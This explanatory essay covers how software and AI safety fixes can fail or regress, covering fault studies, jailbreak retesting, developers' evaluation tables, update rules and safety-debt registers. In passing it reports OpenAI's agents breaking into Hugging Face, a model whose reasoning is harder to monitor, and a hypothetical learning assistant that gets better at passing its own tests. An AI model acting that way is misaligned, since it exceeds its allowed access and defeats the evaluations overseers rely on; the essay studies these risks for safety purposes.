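Software repairs are better documented than mechanical ones because a software project usually stores every change with its date and author. Yin, Yuan and colleagues used such records from Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*. In their samples of fixes for bugs found after release, at least 14.8–24.4% were incorrect and affected users. Concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of tasks that run at once, had the highest rate of incorrect fixes, at 39%.

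Security patches seem to do better. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7% failed to fix the vulnerability completely, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some way. The two studies chose their fixes differently and counted different kinds of fault, so the gap may not reflect a real difference in quality.

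Both rates are far too low for fixes to add as many bugs as they remove. Even if every faulty fix left its bug in place and added another just as serious, a hundred fixes at the 24% rate would remove 76 bugs and add 24. The program would stop improving only if at least half of all fixes were faulty. The published rates are minimums, because some faulty fixes go unnoticed, but a great many would have to go unnoticed for the true rate to reach half.

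A faulty fix can also lead to another faulty fix. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied cases in which the fix for one regression causes the next in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*. Such chains frustrate users but tend to die out if few fixes introduce new bugs. If a fifth of all fixes introduce a bug that needs its own fix, 100 original bugs lead to 20 more, then 4, then about 1, for a total of 125 fixes.

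*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) finds three common causes of incomplete fixes. Some developers treated the symptoms of a crash and missed its underlying cause. Others fixed one module but overlooked similar ones with the same flaw. In a third group, the fix itself contained a new error. Only this third cause is damage done by the repair. The other two leave the original problem partly unfixed, and a search for similar code can catch some of these cases. The researchers wrote a program to run such a search, and it found two more incomplete fixes.

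A narrow safety fix on a chatbot can miss similar cases in the same way. For example, it might block a request for lethal doses framed as a short story but not one framed as a film script. An incomplete fix can also make people overconfident. Woo and colleagues (2025) warn that developers may treat incompletely patched software as safe.

Yin and colleagues also found that the people who wrote and reviewed incorrect fixes often knew too little about the code. Developers who had never touched the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This figure alone doesn't show that their inexperience raised the error rate, because they may have made as large a share of the correct fixes.

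Finding the change that caused a bug is also hard. A common automatic method looks up the previous change to the lines that a fix altered. Rodríguez-Pérez, Serebrenik and colleagues checked four versions of this method against bugs that they had traced by hand, and the share of true positives was never above 63%. Some bugs had not come from any change to the program's code. Researchers who rely on automatic tracing can therefore blame a fix for a fault that was already there or that came from outside the code. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model, where a fix has no particular lines to look up.

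### Whether code decays as changes pile up

Even if few fixes are faulty, each change could leave the program slightly more tangled, so that later changes take more work and go wrong more often. This slow decay would be close to the backlog claim. In *Does Code Decay?*, Eick, Graves and colleagues (1998) looked for such decay in more than 15 years of changes to the software of a telephone switching system, with millions of lines of code. They defined decay as code becoming harder to change, and tracked symptoms such as how many files a single change had to touch. They called the evidence for decay "mixed but on the whole persuasive", and the system's developers agreed with it.

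*Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, a companion study by Graves, Karr and colleagues, counted faults directly in a very large, long-lived system. It found that the number of times a module had changed predicted its faults better than its length did. This fits the failure claim, but it also fits the weak-spot explanation. A module that does something difficult will have more faults and more changes, and its length is a poor measure of difficulty.

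Age by itself had the opposite effect. A module that was on average a year older than an otherwise similar one had about a third fewer faults. In the best model, every past change added to the expected number of faults, but large and recent changes added the most. The harm from a change therefore seems to fade, presumably because people find and remove the faults it introduced.

If the harm from each repair fades, the total levels off, as in Kijima's second model, where a repair can also undo old damage. If each monthly fix adds one fault and the team finds half of the remaining faults before the next release, the program never has more than 2 such faults. If the team found none, the program would have 50 after 50 fixes. A developer's ability to find the faults that fixes introduce can therefore matter more than the number of fixes.

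Old code can also become more secure. In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter published a study of 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. About 61% of its code predated the first of those versions and had not changed since. Over seven and a half years, people reported vulnerabilities in the original code less and less often. The improvement was slow, since half of these vulnerabilities survived at least 2.6 years. Reports could also have fallen because fewer people were searching the old code, so the study is not conclusive, but it contradicts the idea that long-maintained software must get worse.

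The two sets of findings are compatible because much of the OpenBSD code stayed the same while people found its remaining flaws, whereas the telephone software kept changing. A language model that its developer retrains or replaces every few months rarely has such a stable period.

Eick and colleagues also saw hints that decay slows when programmers spend time on perfective maintenance, which means tidying code that already works. A chatbot developer could do the same by taking a system prompt that has grown line by line and rewriting it as one consistent set of instructions. The rewrite would be a large, recent change, and such changes predicted the most faults in the telephone software, so the developer would need to rerun the tests for every instruction that was replaced.

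## How AI developers test updates and record unfinished safety work

Rerunning old tests is the most direct way to catch a fix that damages an earlier one, and OpenAI now does this for at least some safety problems. Developers publish much less about known problems they have put off fixing. Outsiders may see only a worse score in a long report and a promise to keep monitoring.

### Which tests developers repeat

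Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retried the jailbreaks its testers had found in earlier rounds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the aim was to make sure that they all "remain covered". OpenAI also used its latest attack programs to search for new jailbreaks. A developer needs to do both, because a model can resist every known attack and still be easy to break with a new one, as Mitra found with Gemma.

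Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as expected if the rival view is right. The real gain may be smaller if many of these jailbreaks came from attacks that had worked on Sol.

The most useful number for testing the interference claim would be the count of old jailbreaks that worked again after an update, before engineers blocked them again. OpenAI probably has this count, since its reruns would produce it, but its September announcements don't include it. If OpenAI published it for every release, researchers could measure interference between fixes on a leading commercial model, which no published experiment has done.

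By "covered", OpenAI could mean that the model itself refuses or that the whole system blocks the attack, since the company combines trained refusals with filters and later checks for abuse. If a filter catches an old jailbreak, the system passes the test even if the model has gone back to answering it. OpenAI avoids this problem in its tests of disallowed content by running them on the model without the filters and abuse checks.

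Some test results can stop a release. For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment test that can block a model even from use inside the company. It had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI still released Astra even though the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. As an extra safeguard, the company began monitoring all external use in which Astra operates tools.

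### What OpenAI reported for a smaller update

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on 6 August 2026. It had updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, and it ran the same tests on all these versions. The table shows the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules in deliberately difficult conversations. Most of the tests use fixed conversations, but in the third row's test, a program plays the user and responds to the model.

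| Topic | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 6.6% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Self-harm | 15.4% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 18.4% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| Sexual content | 11.2% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gore | 18.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
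| Extremism | 5.7% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% |

Sol did better than GPT-5.3 Instant on the first four rows, but it was significantly worse than the June update on sexual content, gore and self-harm conversations with a simulated user. The rise in extremism failures was small enough to be chance. In the self-harm conversations, the failure rate tripled, which undid more than half of the June update's improvement.

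Sol is a different model from GPT-5.5 Instant and may never have received the training behind the June improvement, so these results don't show that the improvement wore away. If Sol never received that training, the developer failed to carry a fix over to the new model. Users would see the same result either way, but the remedy would be better record keeping rather than gentler training.

OpenAI released Sol despite the self-harm result because it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The release may have been reasonable, since the simulated conversations are much harder than ordinary ones. But a live trial can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose the old model fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and the new model fails in 3. A trial with 100,000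 conversations on each would produce about one failure for the old model and three for the new one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

OpenAI added another safeguard outside the model to keep graphic sexual content from reaching users. Anyone who later changes this safeguard has to know that the model depends on it.

OpenAI also did not test the new versions for AI self-improvement, because Sol's abilities were similar to those of the July version. Its cybersecurity results came from near-final versions of the models, and it said it had added no training designed to improve cyberattack skills after those versions. Both decisions rely on the assumption that a small change has a small effect, which is usually sensible but can leave unexpected effects undetected. OpenAI had a better reason for skipping one biology test. Two of the three tests for its highest danger level were already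 below their limits, so the third could not change the conclusion.

The same update provides evidence that developers learn from past failures. OpenAI tested Sol on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, and it made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. A test built from old failures favours the new model, but the error rate fell by about as much on separate fact-heavy conversations that OpenAI had not chosen for their errors.

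### How often Anthropic tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Since February 2026, the policy has required Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models together (Anthropic, 2026). A revision in May refined how the company updates its assessment of a single model between these reports.

An earlier change to the policy shows why frequent testing can be hard to sustain. Anthropic used to require evaluations every three months, and it completed one round three days late. It said the delay had allowed better tests, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. Testing less often could therefore find more problems if the tests are better, but it also leaves any problem that appears just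 after a test undetected for longer.

The 2024 version of the policy came with a plan for newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic would quickly retrain its filters on each one and retest them. If it could not patch the filters immediately, it could reinforce the restrictions in the model's prompt in the meantime. A line added this way is easy to forget once the filters work. Anthropic's promise to test every change to Claude Code's prompt should help, although it covers only that product.

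### Rules for model updates

For a long time, most updates received no outside oversight. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a study of 143 changelogs by The Future Society, a non-profit. The changelogs came from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. The Future Society judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, for instance by adding abilities or reaching more users. Only 4.8% focused on safety or security.

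Neither percentage measures harm. The 61.1% figure includes ordinary product changes, such as the launch of an iPhone app, because a failure could do more damage when a product has more users. The 4.8% figure probably understates how often companies make safety fixes, since a company has little reason to announce a new filter rule in a changelog. The article reports that updated models answered more graduate-level science and mathematics questions correctly than the original versions.

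The article recommends thorough assessment for updates that add abilities, lighter treatment for minor ones, and fewer hurdles for updates that genuinely reduce risk. The last recommendation makes sense if a safety fix affects only its target. But the company in the overdose example would have described its ban on drug doses as a risk reduction, so a lighter check could have missed the harm to the mother.

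The European Union now has more detailed rules in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to run light, often automated tests at set points in a model's life, such as after a certain amount of time or training. They must carry out a full risk assessment before first releasing a model. If they later make a deliberate change that materially undermines their reasons for considering the model safe enough, they must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. Further training or access to new tools can count as such a change.

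For its most capable models, the company must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. This isn't required if the model hasn't changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than one it has already assessed. Each updated report must include a changelog. The company must also list the conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold, so it has to consider how an old test result could become outdated.

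CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's minimum standard went far beyond industry practice. But the company first decides whether a change is large enough to meet the code's term "materially", and a single line in a system prompt will often seem too small. The code also covers only systemic risks, which come from the abilities of the most advanced models, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot's refusal to help in a medical emergency.

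For several of the most serious kinds of incident, the code requires companies to file an initial report within two to ten days. The deadline for a death is ten days. After any serious incident, the company must also analyse the root cause. The public may never see these analyses, but they could give regulators a more complete record than the explanations companies choose to publish.

### If models learned while in use

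These rules are designed for models that change at identifiable moments. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford Martin AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, considers models that change continuously. Today a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. A model with continual learning would keep adjusting its weights as people used it, so after six months it would differ from the model that evaluators had tested.

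The essay's example is a coding assistant that sometimes refuses requests about security flaws. Some users object that they are security professionals, often truthfully. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in when someone objects, even if no one attacks it. This would be a continuous form of the wear claim, with no update that a developer could test or undo.

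Constant testing would not fully solve the problem, because the assistant could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. The essay suggests requiring a new evaluation once a model has drifted a set amount from its tested version, keeping logs of what the model learned, and separating the parts that hold safety training from the parts that keep learning. None of these methods is fully developed. The EU code would cover part of the problem, because a company can schedule its light tests by time rather than by update.

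Leading models do not yet learn this way on a large scale and, according to the essay, probably will not for some time. But test results can soon be out of date even when a model's weights are frozen. ChatGPT's everyday model changed in May, June and August 2026, so each set of results applied to the current version for only a few weeks or months.

### A register of open safety gaps

A company can test every update and still lose track of the problems it has decided not to fix yet. In *Position*, their paper on AI safety debt, Wallich and Douglas propose that developers record such gaps in a register made up of "debt cards". Each card connects a claim about safety with the evidence for it and the decision the organisation has made. An invented card for the chatbot in the overdose example might look like this:

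| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The chatbot gives emergency advice to anyone who reports an overdose |
| Evidence | It passed 500 test messages in March |
| What has changed since | In June the company told it not to discuss drug doses, and tested that change only with short stories |
| Decision | Rerun the March tests this week, and remove the June instruction if more than five fail |

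The third row is the most valuable because an ordinary test report would still list the March result as a pass, even though the June instruction has made it unreliable. Wallich and Douglas want developers to assess in advance how their evidence will degrade. If the company later lets the chatbot order medicines, the March tests will be even less useful, because they cover what the chatbot writes and not what it does.

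The register also lets managers spot patterns in the small gaps that engineers record, such as ten gaps that all concern medical emergencies. A company that asks only whether each model is safe enough to release might never see such a pattern.

Before leaving a gap open, a developer should compare how quickly it could cause harm with how quickly the developer could detect and stop that harm. OpenAI took four or five days to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, and xAI took 16 hours to switch off Grok after its bad update. Either response would be fast enough for a minor fault, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. But if a chatbot gives unsafe advice about drug doses, a user could die of an overdose within that time, so the developer would have to fix the fault before release or keep the chatbot from answering such questions.

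Future AI systems might be able to close today's gaps with little effort, which is a reason to postpone some repairs. However, later repairs would not undo harm done in the meantime. Developers also still have reason to record the repairs they postpone, because an AI system would have to rediscover a forgotten gap before it could repair it.

A more serious objection is that a company could keep a register and ignore it, as Pittsburgh ignored the repairs that inspectors listed for the Fern Hollow Bridge. To prevent this, each card would need a deadline and a person responsible for it, and someone else would have to check its priority. Publishing every card would also help attackers, so at least part of the register would have to stay private.

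No developer is publicly known to use the register. The closest equivalent is the Frontier Safety Roadmap required by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). It lists safety goals the company has not yet reached, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and grades its own progress, but calls the goals "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it reported achieving two of them. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

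The roadmap covers what Anthropic wants to build, whereas a debt card would record what is wrong with a model already in use. A company could meet every goal on its roadmap and still have many unrepaired faults.

### What research on AI technical debt has measured

Academic research doesn't yet offer developers a tested way to manage such a list. Tukur and colleagues searched four databases and screened 1,236 papers to find the 60 studies in their 2026 review. Poor or unstable data was the most common type of debt, appearing in 45% of the studies, while inadequate testing appeared in 28%. These figures measure how often researchers wrote about a problem, not how often it occurs in real systems or how much damage it does.

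Correction cascades, the type of debt most like a stack of safety fixes, appeared less often, and Tukur and colleagues consider their classification of these cascades provisional. They also found no standard way to measure how severe a debt is, how it spreads, or whether a team has resolved it. Without a standard measure, a company can't tell whether its debt is growing, and researchers can't compare debt between companies.

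The review collects 34 guidelines for reducing safety and security risks, including version control for every component and continuous monitoring. Most sound sensible, but according to the review, their practical value still needs testing in industry. A trial could assign some teams to keep a debt register and others to work as before, then compare how often old safety problems return. Both groups would need the same tests, because the teams with a register would probably look harder for problems.

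### How this compares with bridge inspection

American bridge owners work under rules that are more than 50 years old. The table compares those rules with what AI developers do on their own and with the EU code.

| | US road bridges | AI developers' own practice | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Usually at least every 24 months | Around releases; Anthropic moved from three months to six in 2024 | Before a material change, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
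| Who checks | Inspectors working for the state or the owner, with federal reviews of each state's programme | Mainly the developer | The developer and outside evaluators, unless it can justify doing without them |
| Published results | Ratings on a common scale from 0 to 9 | Scores on tests that each developer chooses | Reports go to the AI Office and may stay private |
| Duty to act | Strict for urgent faults, weak for others at Fern Hollow | The developer decides | The developer must add safeguards until it judges the risk acceptable |

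AI developers test their models more often than inspectors visit bridges, and they should, because a model can change completely in a month. Their main disadvantage is that they have no common rating scale. Bridge inspectors often disagree, but researchers could measure how much because the inspectors all used the same ratings. A regulator could run a similar study by giving one model to several evaluation teams and comparing their verdicts. OpenAI is working with other companies on a shared rating system for jailbreaks, which would be a useful start.

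Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers. The approval requirement makes it less likely that Anthropic picks lenient reviewers, although they still depend on the company for access.

The duty to act has become weaker in one respect. Anthropic used to promise to stop training a model that reached a certain danger level unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this promise partly because it saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors continued. It can still choose to pause. Unlike a city that closes a dangerous bridge, an AI developer has rivals that gain when it stops, so it may not accept a strict duty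 to repair unless the rule also binds its competitors.

### Spending on safety work

No major AI developer appears to publish how much it spends on preventing safety failures and how much on responding to them. OpenAI described the computing cost of monitoring Astra as "significant" but gave no amount. The EU code requires a company's board to oversee the money, staff and computing power available for managing risk, but doesn't require the company to publish figures.

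Spending on reacting to failures would also be hard to separate from spending on preventing them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training systems and strengthened its alignment training, both to respond to that failure and to prevent others. A company could still make a useful start by counting the engineering hours it spends on each safety problem and noting whether the work began before or after the problem reached users. If it also recorded when it first learned of each problem, it could check whether older problems take longer to fix.
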